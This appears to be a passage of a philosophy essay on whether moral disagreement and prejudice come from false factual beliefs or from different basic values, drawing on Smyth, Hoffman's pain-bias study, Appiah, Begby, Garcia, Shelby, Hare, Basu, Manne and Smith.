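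Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) give a similar present-day example in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, the claim that "the Covid-19 lockdowns were an overreaction". It sounds like a description, but whether people accept it may depend on how they weigh freedom against public health.

Smyth's other reason is that people often defend a moral view with facts that didn't lead them to it. A man who wants to exterminate cockroaches says they spread disease. If he learned they don't, he would probably still want to exterminate them, because he finds them disgusting. Similarly, supporters of the death penalty often say it deters murderers. Smyth expects most would still support it if they learned it doesn't, because they think the worst criminals deserve to die. He cites research that found that much of the support comes from such feelings of retribution.

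He then estimates how often ignorance could fully explain a disagreement, using Jonathan Haidt's theory that most moral judgements come from intuition and people look for reasons afterwards. He supposes that 75 per cent of moral beliefs come from gut feeling and 25 per cent from factual beliefs, and pairs the beliefs at random.

| Source of the two opposed beliefs | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
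| Gut feeling on both sides | 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% |
| Gut feeling on one side, factual belief on the other | 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 38% |
| Factual belief on both sides | 0.25 × 0.25 = 6% |

Smyth concludes that factual ignorance can definitively explain away only 6 per cent of disagreements. But he allows in a note that it can explain some of the mixed cases too, which would raise the maximum to 44 per cent. The 75 per cent is also an assumption he made for illustration, and nobody has measured it.

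The best reply to Smyth is that most moral beliefs probably have several causes, and ignorance may be one of them. Suppose Dora and Evan each judge the death penalty by adding how strongly they feel that murderers deserve it to how much they think it deters, then subtracting their horror of executions.

| | Desert | Believed deterrence | Horror of executions | Score | Score if it deters nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
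| Dora | 4 | 5 | 6 | +3 | −2 |
| Evan | 8 | 5 | 6 | +7 | +2 |

Dora and Evan both start in favour of the death penalty, and believing that it deters crime adds 5 points to each of their scores. If they learn that executions deter nobody, only Dora turns against it. Smyth suggests that people ask themselves whether they would change their views if the other side were right about deterrence. Evan could honestly answer no, although the belief accounts for most of his original score. Smyth's question therefore doesn't reveal that a belief contributes to someone's view when their other reasons are enough to support it.

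Factual beliefs can also shape people's attitudes through feelings. Perhaps the man who hates cockroaches heard as a child that they carry disease, and the disgust stayed with him after he had forgotten the reason. In that case the belief caused his disgust, even if correcting it now wouldn't change how he feels. This helps a realist who only needs to explain how people went wrong, but not Boyd, who claimed that agreement on the facts would lead to moral agreement.

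Smyth could grant all of this, since he accepts that non-moral beliefs at least partly explain moral ones. His more modest conclusion still holds. Aristotle gave a false reason for slavery, but that is weak evidence that the false belief made him support it, and Wedgwood needs stronger evidence. But Smyth hasn't shown that ignorance plays only a small part in moral disagreement, because his figure depends on assigning each belief a single source.

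### What a convincing study would need

Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another approve of an act. To test whether different factual beliefs explain the gap, researchers would first ask both groups what they think is happening, whom it hurts and how badly, what would follow if nobody did it, and whether the victim lives on after death. They could then compare only people who gave the same answers, or correct people's mistakes and check that they accepted the corrections. If the gap fell from 40 points to 5, factual differences would explain most of it. If it fell only to 35, anyone who still claimed that the groups shared the same values would have to say which factual difference the researchers had missed.

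The participants would also have to reason well. Stich and colleagues point out that working memory and skill at judging intentions affect moral judgements, so people with identical principles can reach different verdicts. People may also need time to reflect. Fitzpatrick, in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, argues that people absorb the norms around them and rarely compare them with their other beliefs, so differences like the one over honour might disappear if they did. This is possible, but the honour studies didn't ask anyone to reflect. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as reasoning badly. Many think emotion distorts moral judgement, while others think it can inform it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), confident estimates of how much disagreement is fundamental may be premature until philosophers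 settle such questions.

Moral disagreement can also shrink because people conform to a group. Hassan describes a 1936 experiment in which people watched a spot of light in a dark room and said how far it appeared to move. Their estimates differed widely at first but gradually converged when they had to answer in front of a group. Participants who discussed the facts of a moral case together might converge in the same way, so a good study would have them answer in private.

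Smyth thinks disagreement among real people is no evidence about what ideal reasoners would believe. That seems too strong. If people still disagreed about as much after researchers had corrected every error they could find, it would be reasonable to expect some of the disagreement to persist even without the errors they missed.

No study has yet met this standard. Stich and colleagues say that only Brandt and Peng's group have looked systematically for factual differences behind moral ones. A search that finds no such differences is weaker evidence than a comparison of people who hold the same factual beliefs. In 2005, Doris and Stich argued that the honour studies counted against the idea that rational argument leads people to agree on important moral issues. Stich and his later co-authors concluded that experiments had not yet made a convincing case that different groups hold different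 moral principles. Boyd's claim that agreement on the facts would end almost all moral disagreement is no better supported.

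## Prejudice as false belief under shared moral criteria

Boyd's claim that moral disagreement comes mostly from ignorance has a counterpart for prejudice. On the false-belief account, a prejudiced person starts from the same principles as his neighbours and goes wrong about the facts. The blood libel, an accusation that Christians in medieval Europe repeatedly made against Jews, fits this pattern:

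1. People who murder children deserve punishment.
2. The Jews of this town murder Christian children for their rituals.
3. Therefore the Jews of this town deserve punishment.

Almost everybody accepts the first line, and the third follows from the first two, so the only error is in the second. Someone who believed the second line and felt no anger would seem callous by ordinary standards, so on this account the accuser's anger comes from the same concern for children that other people have. Other principles can lead to prejudice in the same way. An employer who wants to reward merit and believes women can't do mathematics will turn women away from engineering jobs and think he is being fair.

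The argument is valid only if the second line covers every Jew in the town. An accuser who believes that two men killed a child has grounds for punishing only those two. To condemn the rest, he must either believe that they took part, which is another factual mistake, or hold people responsible for crimes that others of their religion commit. Few people accept collective guilt when the criminal belongs to their own group, so an accuser who relied on it would not be applying shared criteria.

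### The doctors who defended slavery

Physicians in nineteenth-century America supplied false premises of this kind for slavery. According to Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, doctors claimed that Black people had thicker skulls, less sensitive nervous systems and diseases inherent in dark skin. Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, described a disease that supposedly made them "insensible to pain when subjected to punishment". Other doctors believed that Black patients could go through surgery with little or no pain. Their reasoning comes out roughly like this:

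1. It is wrong to inflict severe pain on people without a very good reason.
2. Black people feel little pain.
3. Therefore this rule does not forbid flogging them or experimenting on them.

Slavery's opponents accepted the first line too, and relied on it when they publicised floggings. The second line persisted after slavery ended. During the Second World War, the US military secretly tested mustard gas on Black soldiers, and Hoffman and colleagues attribute such experiments partly to the assumption that Black bodies were more resistant to injury.

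The argument could defend only part of slavery, though, because a man who felt no pain would still lose his freedom, his wages and perhaps his children. To defend slavery as a whole, its supporters also had to claim that it suited the people enslaved. Runaways were evidence against that claim, and in 1851 Cartwright explained them away by attributing their escapes to a disease he named drapetomania. Anyone who accepted this diagnosis no longer had to treat an escape as evidence that a slave wanted to be free.

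It is also doubtful that slave owners believed the second line. An owner who flogs a man to make him work expects the flogging to hurt. Smyth's warning about Aristotle applies here too, since someone who gives a false reason for slavery may not have been moved by it. But a reader in a distant city who owned no slaves, had never seen a flogging and trusted the doctors could have been like Ben, who opposed the newcomers only because he believed a false story about them. The false-belief account may therefore be right about many of the people who accept a prejudice, even if it is wrong about those who invent it.

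### Medical trainees and their patients' pain

Doctors and their patients share the aim of relieving pain, so a hospital is a good place to look for harm caused by false beliefs without hostility. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of people with broken limbs in which emergency staff gave painkillers to 74 per cent of white patients but only 57 per cent of Black patients, although both groups reported similar pain.

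To test whether beliefs like Cartwright's still contribute to such differences, Hoffman and colleagues recruited 222 white medical students and residents (qualified doctors still in training). Each participant read about a Black patient and a white patient, one with a broken ankle and the other with a kidney stone. The researchers varied which patient had which complaint. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a medicine. The researchers counted a narcotic as accurate treatment because most of the ten experienced physicians they consulted would have prescribed one.

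The participants also judged fifteen statements about biological differences between Black and white people, eleven of them false, on a scale from 1 (definitely untrue) to 6 (definitely true). Half of the participants thought at least one of the false statements was possibly, probably or definitely true. The table compares people one standard deviation above and below the average in their acceptance of the false statements.

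| | Stronger belief | Weaker belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating for the Black patient, compared with the white patient | 0.45 points lower | 0.48 points higher |
| Accurate treatment for the Black patient, compared with the white patient | 15 percentage points less often | No reliable difference |

The false-belief account predicts this result. A trainee who wants to relieve pain, and thinks one patient has less of it, will give that patient a weaker drug. Ill will doesn't seem to explain the result, because earlier studies mostly found that people's racial attitudes didn't predict how they judged or treated Black patients' pain. In a University of Virginia press release (2016), the researchers point out that many people who reject prejudice still believe in these biological differences.

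The evidence is weaker than it first appears. People in the "stronger belief" column averaged about 2.7 on the scale, between "probably untrue" and "possibly untrue". Most of them doubted the false statements, but less firmly than the others did. The treatment result narrowly missed statistical significance in two of the researchers' models for yes-or-no outcomes. Because the researchers didn't change participants' beliefs, the study can't show that those beliefs caused the difference in treatment.

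More awkwardly, the trainees' ratings of the Black patient hardly varied with their beliefs. Those who accepted more of the false statements rated the white patient's pain higher. That could still be an effect of belief, since most of the false statements imply that white bodies are frailer. But Hoffman and colleagues suggest that it may instead reflect extra sympathy for members of one's own group. In The Rheumatologist, the researcher Drwecki attributes biased pain treatment to a lack of empathy for Black people. Either explanation would make some of the trainees a little like Carl, who gives outsiders' welfare less weight.

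In a separate experiment with 92 white adults who had no medical training, the false beliefs were associated with lower pain ratings for a Black person as well as higher ratings for a white person. That pattern fits the false-belief account better, but these participants were not treating patients.

### Allport's test

Many of the trainees may have been mistaken rather than prejudiced. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), a book that shaped later research, the psychologist Gordon Allport defined ethnic prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". He held that a prejudgment becomes a prejudice only if the person keeps it after encountering evidence that should overturn it. By this definition, a first-year student who thinks that Black people's blood clots faster has only made a prejudgment if he drops the idea after a lecture on blood, but is prejudiced if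 he keeps it.

The study didn't follow individual students through their lectures, but it shows how common some of the beliefs were at each stage of training.

| Share who thought it at least possibly true that Black people have... | First-years (63) | Second-years (72) | Third-years (59) | Residents (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thicker skin | 40% | 42% | 22% | 25% |
| blood that clots faster | 29% | 17% | 3% | 4% |
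| less sensitive nerve endings | 8% | 14% | 0% | 4% |

The belief about blood is rare by the third year. Each stage includes different people, and there were few residents, so the drop may not be due to training. If training does explain it, most of the first-years who held that belief were not prejudiced according to Allport's test, though their error could have harmed a patient in the meantime. The belief about skin seems to be more persistent.

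Allport's definition supports part of the false-belief account, because it makes the dislike depend on the generalisation. But his test raises a problem for the account, because it counts people as prejudiced only if they keep their view after learning the facts. Ben changed his vote as soon as he learned the true figure for the harm, so by this test he was never prejudiced. The people who do count as prejudiced are the hardest to describe as merely mistaken. A defender of the account has to explain why someone who shares other people's values, and is wrong only about the facts, doesn't correct his beliefs when he can.

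### Appiah on two kinds of racism

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *The invention of Africa*, distinguishes racists who should change their minds when shown the facts from those whose minds the facts could not change. He begins with what he calls racialism, the belief that humanity divides into a few races, each with an inherited essence that shapes its members' character and abilities as well as their looks. Appiah thinks this belief is false, but he treats it as an intellectual mistake rather than a moral one because it includes no view about who deserves what.

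An extrinsic racist also believes that racial essence makes some races less honest, brave or intelligent, and treats their members worse for that reason. Most people accept such qualities as grounds for treating individuals differently, at least for some purposes. Someone who won't lend money to members of a certain race because he believes they are dishonest is applying an ordinary rule against lending to dishonest people. Evidence that the race is as honest as any other should end his discrimination.

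An intrinsic racist prefers members of his own race simply because they belong to it. Appiah compares this to family feeling, such as the special interest people take in a cousin because she is a cousin, whether or not she is clever or kind. Evidence about the achievements of other races therefore gives an intrinsic racist no reason to treat their members as he treats his own.

The false-belief account is therefore an account of extrinsic racism. *Racist Value Judgments as Objectively False Beliefs* (Clough and Loges, 2008) discusses a passage in which the philosopher Andrew Valls makes this connection explicit. Valls writes that if an extrinsic racist is right about which qualities matter morally and how they matter, her basic moral position may be unobjectionable, and her error is about which people have those qualities.

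It is hard to tell from what people say which kind of racist they are. Appiah expects most intrinsic racists to express extrinsic beliefs, and says that some people who profess such beliefs are insincere. His example is Alexander Crummell, an African-American priest who moved to Liberia and helped found African nationalism. Crummell had a low opinion of African cultures and high hopes for the "Negro race", and he wrote about the essential qualities of races as an extrinsic racist would. But he also spoke of Africa's "natural call" on Black people everywhere. Appiah suspects that Crummell's loyalty was fundamentally intrinsic, and that he would have kept it even if he had discovered that race has nothing to do with moral capacity.

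Clough and Loges try to extend the false-belief account to intrinsic racism. They argue that a person who prefers one race to another must pick out a feature that its members share, but human groups overlap so much that any such feature will be missing in some members and present in some outsiders. This is a good argument against someone who values his own people for their intelligence, but that person is an extrinsic racist. An intrinsic racist who values common ancestry for its own sake hasn't claimed that his people share any other quality. He could learn from genetics that his race has vaguer boundaries than he thought and still prefer the people inside them.

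### Whether the belief is itself a wrong

In *What Is Racism?*, Appiah (2024) restates his view in terms of ideology. He argues that racism involves beliefs in racial essences and in the superiority of some races, and that these beliefs show up in people's feelings and in how institutions treat people. In an article from the same year, he argues that racism must be more than a belief in races, since that belief can be a purely intellectual error and racism is a moral one. In his view, the fundamental wrong of racism is the oppression of one racial group to the advantage of another.

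Aness Webster (2024), in *Moral status of believing in races*, disputes the claim that belief in racial essences can be innocent. She first rejects the easy argument that anyone who holds this belief must rank the races. She imagines a world whose inhabitants value three races equally and think that one is honest but tactless, another is brave but foolhardy, and the third is kind but neglects itself. These people believe in racial essences without believing that any race is superior. But they still attribute a person's honesty to her race instead of to her own choices and efforts. Webster argues that this is stereotyping, which Appiah himself considers a moral error. He treats stereotyping as a bad effect of racialism, whereas she thinks a racialist is stereotyping simply by holding the belief.

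If Webster is right, people can wrong others just by what they believe about them. This could be consistent with the false-belief account, which explains where prejudice comes from and need not excuse it. People can share the principle that everyone should be judged on their own merits, yet break it because they are mistaken about how character develops.

Anna Smajdor, who also replied to Appiah, argues that people shouldn't base their belief in moral equality on empirical claims, and that most who say they do are wrong about their own motives. If a sound study found that one group was on average slightly worse at arithmetic than another, Ann would not conclude that the suffering of the first group's members mattered less. So Ann must avoid prejudice partly because she refuses to let certain facts affect how much a person counts, and not only because her beliefs about groups are correct.

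This limits what the false-belief account can explain. It works when the supposed trait would justify the treatment by ordinary standards, as insensitivity to pain would justify a weaker painkiller. But most people do not accept low intelligence as a reason to own somebody, even if the claim about it were true. A slaveholder who appealed to it had the facts wrong and also relied on a moral premise that his opponents rejected. Aristotle's defence comes closer to fitting the account, because he claimed that slavery was good for the slaves.

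### Reasonable people with bad evidence

Appiah thinks facts fail to move a sincere extrinsic racist because the racist suffers from a "cognitive incapacity", an inability to change his mind. He thinks this incapacity is common, especially among people whose beliefs justify their advantages. For example, students from private schools keep believing that their university places prove their superior talent, despite evidence that better preparation had a lot to do with it. In an earlier essay, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Extrinsic, Intrinsic & Cultural Racisms* (2014) quotes, Appiah defines racial prejudice as a "deformation of rationality in judgment". In his view, someone from a remote place who believed demeaning things about white people, but easily gave up those beliefs when shown the evidence, would not be a racist.

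Endre Begby, in *The Epistemology of Prejudice* (2013), doubts that prejudice has to involve any such failure. He regards a prejudice as a negative stereotype about a group, and asks how people come to hold one. A boy called Johnny notices that the best students in his mathematics class are all boys. He may be rational to infer that boys are better at mathematics, because his evidence suggests it. Most people get their stereotypes from others. Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* points out that families and schools spread prejudice, and that what they tell a child is evidence, potentially very strong. A child has to rely on the same parents and teachers for nearly everything else she knows.

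Begby also thinks that a prejudice is usually a generic claim, like "dogs bite", which remains true although many dogs never bite anyone. In his view, philosophers have mistaken it for a claim about every member of a group, which a single exception would refute. Appiah jokes that the extrinsic racist's best friends have always been Jewish, and takes this as a sign that the racist doesn't respond to evidence. But if the man believes only that Jews *tend* to be greedy, a generous Jewish friend doesn't refute his belief. He would need to notice that generosity is as common among Jews as among other people, and few people keep track of that.

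A stereotype, like any other belief, reasonably affects how the person who holds it interprets what he hears next. *Prejudice*, a review of Begby's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes another mechanism, which Begby calls evidential preemption, in which a speaker makes a claim and also tells the listener to discount anyone who denies it.

Suppose Ben is 80 per cent sure that the story about the newcomers is true, and then reads in a city newspaper that they are harmless. He thinks the paper would be 90 per cent likely to print this if they were harmless and 20 per cent likely if they weren't, so his confidence in the story should fall to about 47 per cent. But if the neighbour who told him the story also warned him that the paper always defends newcomers, he would expect the same article either way, and his confidence should stay at 80 per cent. He would have reasoned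 correctly, though he may have been wrong to trust his neighbour.

### Beliefs that outlast refutation

Begby offers the false-belief account's best reply to the problem that Allport's test raises. A person can keep a belief after it has been refuted because everything else he has heard gives him good reason to distrust the people refuting it. In that case, his stubbornness comes from his sources, and we can't infer from it whether he cares less for outsiders than other people do.

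The reply is convincing for people who know an out-group mainly by hearsay. If it is right, they will change their minds when corrected by someone they trust or by enough experience of their own. It doesn't explain the slave owner, who saw evidence of pain every day and had no need to rely on a doctor's report. A defender of shared criteria needs a different argument for such people, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers one.

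Anderson (2024), in *A Epistemologia da Justiça*, the Portuguese translation of a 2020 article, accepts that people often bend the facts to suit their side. She points out that Americans of different parties disagree more about whether laws allowing concealed guns raise the murder rate than about whether schools should allow prayer. But neither side would dispute the effect on murders unless both thought murder was bad. She argues that unjust societies likewise always depend on false claims about their victims, because it is easier to misdirect people's sympathy and sense of fairness than to attack those feelings openly. If slaveholders had not cared at all about Black people's pain, they would have had no use for a doctor who denied it.

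This keeps the shared criteria but gives up the claim that the false belief came first, since people who distort the facts in this way have adopted a belief as an excuse. Anderson's evidence that moral feelings naturally extend to everyone has also weakened. Part of it is that babies prefer characters who help others, but the 37-laboratory replication of the hill experiment did not find this preference.

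Needing an excuse also doesn't show that someone cares about outsiders as much as other people do. In the example of the town and the newcomers, Ann would vote against letting them settle only if she believed they would do more than 10 points of harm. Carl counts the newcomers' benefit at a tenth of its value, so he would vote against them if he believed they would do more than 1 point of harm. If the true harm were 0.5, both would need a false belief to oppose the newcomers, but Carl's could be much closer to the truth.

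## Prejudice as ill will or as a different standard of who counts

A small falsehood is enough to turn Carl against the newcomers, because he counts their welfare at only a tenth. Other people may be prejudiced without believing anything false. In *The Heart of Racism* (1996), the philosopher Jorge Garcia argued that racism lies in what people want and care about, not in what they believe. He defined it as ill will towards people, or disregard for their interests, because of their race. On this view, a woman who knows that the Black couple next door are honest and hardworking is still a racist if, because they are Black, she hopes their shop will fail.

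Garcia sorts racist actions in a similar way, in a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare quotes. Some people try to injure others because of their race. Others don't intend to injure anyone, but take no care to avoid it because the victims' needs don't matter to them. Garcia also counts an action as racist, in a weaker sense, if it comes largely from a belief the person holds because he already dislikes the group.

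Disregard is a difference in scope of concern, as in Carl's case. Ill will is better described as a difference in basic values, because the person wants the newcomers to do badly, which neither Ann nor Carl wants. Greg, who bears them ill will, gives their welfare a weight of −0.5. If everyone learned that the newcomers would do the town no harm, Carl's score would be +1 and he would vote to admit them, but Greg's would be −5 and he would vote against it.

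Some true information would make Greg more hostile. Suppose he and Carl both know that the harm is 2 but think the newcomers would gain only 4 from settling in the town, when they would gain 10. Correcting this error raises Carl's score from −1.6 to −1. It lowers Greg's from −4 to −7, because he dislikes the newcomers and now knows they would gain more than he thought.

### Shelby's objections

The philosopher Tommie Shelby criticised this account in 2002, objecting in part that it is hard to identify racist attitudes without referring to racist beliefs. Suppose a landlord dislikes a Black tenant. He may dislike the tenant's music or politics, or the tenant may remind him of someone else he dislikes. If he also thinks that Black people are dirty, it is easy to see why his hostility counts as racist, but without any such belief it is less clear what makes it racial.

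Garcia's definition suggests a reply. For his hostility to be racial, the landlord must act because of what he believes the tenant's race to be. That belief may be true, and he needn't think that members of that race have anything else in common. An investigator could send him pairs of applicants, one white and one Black, with the same income, references and habits. If he accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones, his hostility is racial whatever he believes about Black people.

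This reply shows that racism without demeaning beliefs is possible and detectable, but not that it is common. Most landlords who turned away every Black applicant would probably have a story about why, and Shelby could say that such stories are a normal part of racism even if they aren't essential to it.

His other objection concerns people who mean no harm. Ballivian (2021), in *Defining Racism*, quotes Shelby's claim that racism exists whenever people with racist beliefs act on them at home, in business or in politics, whether or not they do so "with a racist heart". Shelby therefore treats racism as an ideology, a set of beliefs that helps one group keep oppressing another. His account covers a medical student who learned from a textbook that Black patients feel less pain and therefore gives them weaker drugs. Garcia's account covers her only if dislike or disregard lies behind her belief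 or her treatment of patients.

Part of this dispute is about whom to call "racist". Some people are misinformed and others are hostile, and they would respond differently to correction. The student would prescribe differently once she knew the facts, but the woman who hopes the shop fails already knows them.

### A Nazi who would accept his own death

If facts won't move someone like Greg, an appeal to consistency might. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held that a moral "ought" is a kind of instruction, and that anyone who gives it must apply it to every relevantly similar case, including cases in which he would be the one to suffer. Philosophers call this requirement universalisability. *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, an encyclopedia article, illustrates it with Captain Bligh of the *Bounty*, who thinks he ought to flog a disobedient sailor called Burkitt. The test goes like this:

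1. Bligh says that he ought to flog Burkitt.
2. He must then agree that anyone in his position ought to flog anyone in Burkitt's.
3. So he must accept the instruction "Let me be flogged if I am in Burkitt's position".
4. He can't accept it, because he doesn't want to be flogged. He has to withdraw his original claim.

Most bigots fail this test because they make an exception for themselves. An employer who says he ought to reject Black applicants would usually be outraged if someone rejected him for the colour of his skin. Being white doesn't exempt him, because the test is whether he would accept the same treatment if he were Black. The argument doesn't depend on any facts about Black people, so it could work on an employer who has no false beliefs about them.

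The exception is the person Hare called a fanatic. Philosophy Now's *RM Hare 1919 2002* describes a sincere Nazi who says that all Jews should be killed, and who accepts that he should be killed too if he turned out to be Jewish. The test relies on a bigot having other desires that conflict with his rule, but this man wants a world without Jews more than he wants to live, and consistency can't determine which desire ought to be stronger.

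In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that a person who fully imagines being in someone else's place comes to want for himself, in that place, what the other person wants. A Nazi would then have to weigh his ideal against the wish to live of every Jew he wants to kill. But he can know that he would object in their position without objecting now, just as a sober man may know that after six drinks he will want to drive home, and still want his friends to take his keys.

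Much less extreme people can pass the test too. Carl could say that every town should put its own residents first, and accept that other towns would turn him away. Greg could admit that he simply dislikes the newcomers and isn't claiming that anyone *ought* to keep them out. The test also seems to condemn people who have done nothing wrong. A guilty prisoner could ask the judge whether she would accept prison in his place. She presumably wouldn't, so under the test she would have to stop sentencing criminals.

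Hare's fanatic differs from other people in his basic values, not in being partial to himself, since he would apply the rule to his own family. Hare assumes that he is sincere and consistent, but not that he is well informed. Real Nazis also believed that Jews were conspiring against Germany, and one who gave up every such belief might no longer want anyone killed. So the example shows that a prejudice could survive any appeal to consistency, but not that one has survived both consistency and the facts.

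### When the evidence supports the belief

The philosopher Rima Basu questions a different part of the false-belief account, the assumption that prejudiced beliefs are objectionable because they are false or badly reasoned. She argues that in a society with a long history of racism, the evidence may favour some demeaning beliefs. In a hypothetical restaurant, six in ten diners from one racial group tip badly, compared with four in ten of everyone else. A waiter notices this and expects a bad tip from a man in that group as soon as the man sits down. The pattern is real, and the waiter may feel no hostility.

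Basu thinks the waiter has still wronged the diner, even if the diner does tip badly. People care about what others think of them as well as how others treat them, and the waiter has judged the diner by his race. In her view, what people should believe about one another depends on morality as well as evidence.

A common objection is that people can't choose their beliefs. The waiter can't forget at will what he has seen, even if he gives every table the same service. Basu replies that people have enough control over their beliefs to be responsible for them. This is partly plausible, because the waiter can stop keeping a tally, or wait to see what the man is like. It is less clear what he should believe about the chance of a tip if somebody asks him to bet on it.

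If Basu is right, someone could correct all his factual errors and still wrong people by what he believes about them. But she is explaining what makes such beliefs wrong, not why people hold them. The waiter could have the same basic values as anyone else and care no less about these diners, so his case is not evidence for the ill-will account.

### Approving of hierarchy

Some people openly want groups to be unequal. Psychologists call this preference social dominance orientation, and twin studies have found it to be partly heritable. Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius and colleagues introduced a measure of it in 1994. High scorers tended to hold more racist views, show less empathy and give less support to civil rights policies.

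Versions of the questionnaire mix two kinds of statement. The statement that some groups are simply inferior to others is partly a claim about what those groups are like, and someone might give it up after learning more. But a person could agree that it's fine for some groups to have a better chance in life than others while knowing exactly how talented and hardworking the disadvantaged groups are.

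Agreement with that second statement reflects a basic value only if the person wants hierarchy for its own sake. He may instead think that equal societies fall into disorder, which makes his approval a derived value that depends on a factual claim. Or he may expect his own group to be on top. Pratto and colleagues found that men scored higher than women, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Someone who liked hierarchy only when his own group was on top would fail Hare's test, and his real difference from other people would be in scope of concern.

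A society can teach its members that supporting a racial hierarchy is part of good character. Fischer, in *Racism as Civic Vice*, builds on Aristotle's idea that being a good citizen depends on the kind of state a person lives in, just as being a good sailor depends on whether one rows or keeps lookout. Fischer remarks that Louis XIV would have sent the civil rights campaigner Fannie Lou Hamer to the Bastille. For Fischer, a racist is someone whose character reflects the values of racial supremacy, which include its own versions of justice, freedom and the common good. Such a person can have learned his society's values well, and by its standards he isn't making a mistake.

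### Disliking people for their values

People also dislike groups that they think oppose what they care about. For years psychologists studying prejudice asked mostly about groups that people associate with the left, and they reported that conservatives were more prejudiced than liberals. John Chambers, Barry Schlenker and Brian Collisson (2013) asked about groups on both sides and found that conservatives were more hostile than liberals to gay people and African Americans, but less hostile to businesspeople and Christian fundamentalists.

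Chambers and colleagues then separated race from politics by describing a Black or white person with either liberal or conservative opinions. Liberals and conservatives both preferred the person who agreed with them, by similar amounts, and the person's race made no difference. In a 2014 review of this and similar research, the psychologist Mark Brandt (not the Brandt who studied the Hopi) and colleagues concluded that people on the left and the right are about equally intolerant of groups whose values they think conflict with their own.

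This could mean that some apparent racial prejudice is dislike of the politics people associate with a race. But participants who knew they were rating a Black or white stranger may have tried not to appear racist, and few people feel a similar need to hide their dislike of political opponents. The findings also don't show how people judge a stranger when they see his face but don't know his opinions, as is often the case for landlords and police officers.

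In these cases, a difference in basic values may lead people to differ over who counts. A man who values religious tradition thinks that atheists want to destroy it, and comes to care less about what happens to them. If they only want to stay away from church themselves, he has misjudged their values, and learning this might soften his attitude. But if they do want to close his church, learning more about them could make him dislike them more.

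### Whether persecutors think their victims are human

The worst treatment of out-groups may seem to require the false belief that their members are not human. Slave owners called the people they owned beasts, and Nazi propagandists called Jews rats. If they meant this literally, they could have agreed that murdering human beings is wrong but been mistaken about who was human. In psychology, the dehumanisation hypothesis is the idea that such beliefs make it easier to harm people.

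In *Beastly*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2017) illustrates the idea with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A soldier hunts hideous creatures called roaches until his brain implant fails and he discovers that it has been making ordinary people look like monsters. Bloom doubts that real killers need anything like the implant. They often know that their victims are human, and moral convictions often drive them to violence.

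The philosopher Kate Manne (2016), in *Humanism*, explains why recognising someone as human may not protect them. Only a human being can love you, be your friend, become your rival, betray you or seem to you an inferior who has forgotten her place. Manne accepts that seeing another person's humanity tends to make people kinder, but argues that it can also make them hostile, and that the hostility may outweigh the kindness.

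Her main example is Elliot Rodger, who carried out a massacre in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. He had announced that he would punish the women of a sorority house for ignoring him and preferring other men. He wanted these women's love, believed they were free to give it, and hated them for giving it to someone else, so he didn't think of them as objects. Learning more about their thoughts and feelings would not obviously have helped.

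Manne also disputes an example the other side often uses. George Orwell once had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War, but the man was running while holding up his trousers, and Orwell no longer felt like firing. Some philosophers say that he had recognised a fellow human being. Manne suggests that the man had become ridiculous and helpless, so Orwell stopped seeing him as an enemy. Both readings fit the story, and Orwell said that the incident didn't prove very much.

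On Manne's account, many persecutors think their victims are guilty. Privileged people absorb rules about who should defer to whom, and they take offence when someone breaks them. She mentions interviews in which white men complained that a Black woman hired ahead of them had taken "their" job. They knew she was human and may have known she was qualified. Their mistake was to assume that the job belonged to them, which is a moral view about rank. If that view is basic, correcting their facts won't remove it.

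In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis*, the psychologist Harriet Over (2020) adds that people don't treat out-groups like animals or objects even in supposedly textbook cases. In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) reply that she attacks a straw man and ignores much of the research. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, also think she exaggerates what the field claims, though they find her positive suggestions useful.

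### Human and subhuman at once

In *Real Dehumanization*, the philosopher David Livingstone Smith (2025) accepts much of what the sceptics say about behaviour. Slave owners tried to convert their slaves to Christianity or to keep it from them, and people do neither with animals. But Smith thinks that people who dehumanise others hold two contradictory beliefs. They see the victim as human, but they also believe a trusted authority, such as a priest or a scientist, who says that he isn't. In the same way, people can believe a physicist who says that a chair is mostly empty space while still seeing it as solid.

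Smith thinks the contradiction makes the victims frightening. A wolf is merely dangerous, while a werewolf is horrifying because it is both man and wolf. This would explain why persecutors are often crueller to people they call animals than to actual animals.

Smith relies mainly on what persecutors have said. A woman called Maria took part in a 1993 pogrom in the Romanian village of Hadareni, in which a mob killed three Roma men. She told a reporter that Roma were "not really people", but she also called them criminals, though only people can be criminals. Manne's side would take the first remark as an insult, while Smith thinks Maria may have believed both.

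The doctors who killed disabled children for the Nazis are clearer cases. Wilhelm Bayer, who ran a children's hospital in Hamburg, said after the war that he couldn't have committed a crime against humanity because his patients were not human beings. He was defending himself against a criminal charge, so he had a reason to say this even if he didn't believe it. There is better evidence that Werner Catel, another doctor in the programme, was sincere. In a 1964 magazine interview, he was still calling such children "soulless beings" and arguing that doctors should be allowed to kill them.

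Smith admits that most statements about racial groups are less clear, but he says some are just as clear. One participant in the Rwandan genocide said he and others had not known that the Tutsi were human beings. Smith observes that psychologists who record people calling a group subhuman almost never ask them whether they mean it literally. He knows of one exception, a study by Alexander Landry and colleagues, in which a significant proportion said they did.

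Smith's theory is hard to refute with evidence from behaviour, because it is consistent with a slave owner treating a man either as a beast or as a person. The theory therefore depends heavily on what people say, and persecutors have reasons to lie. More studies in which people are asked whether they literally think of others as subhuman would help, if they answer honestly.

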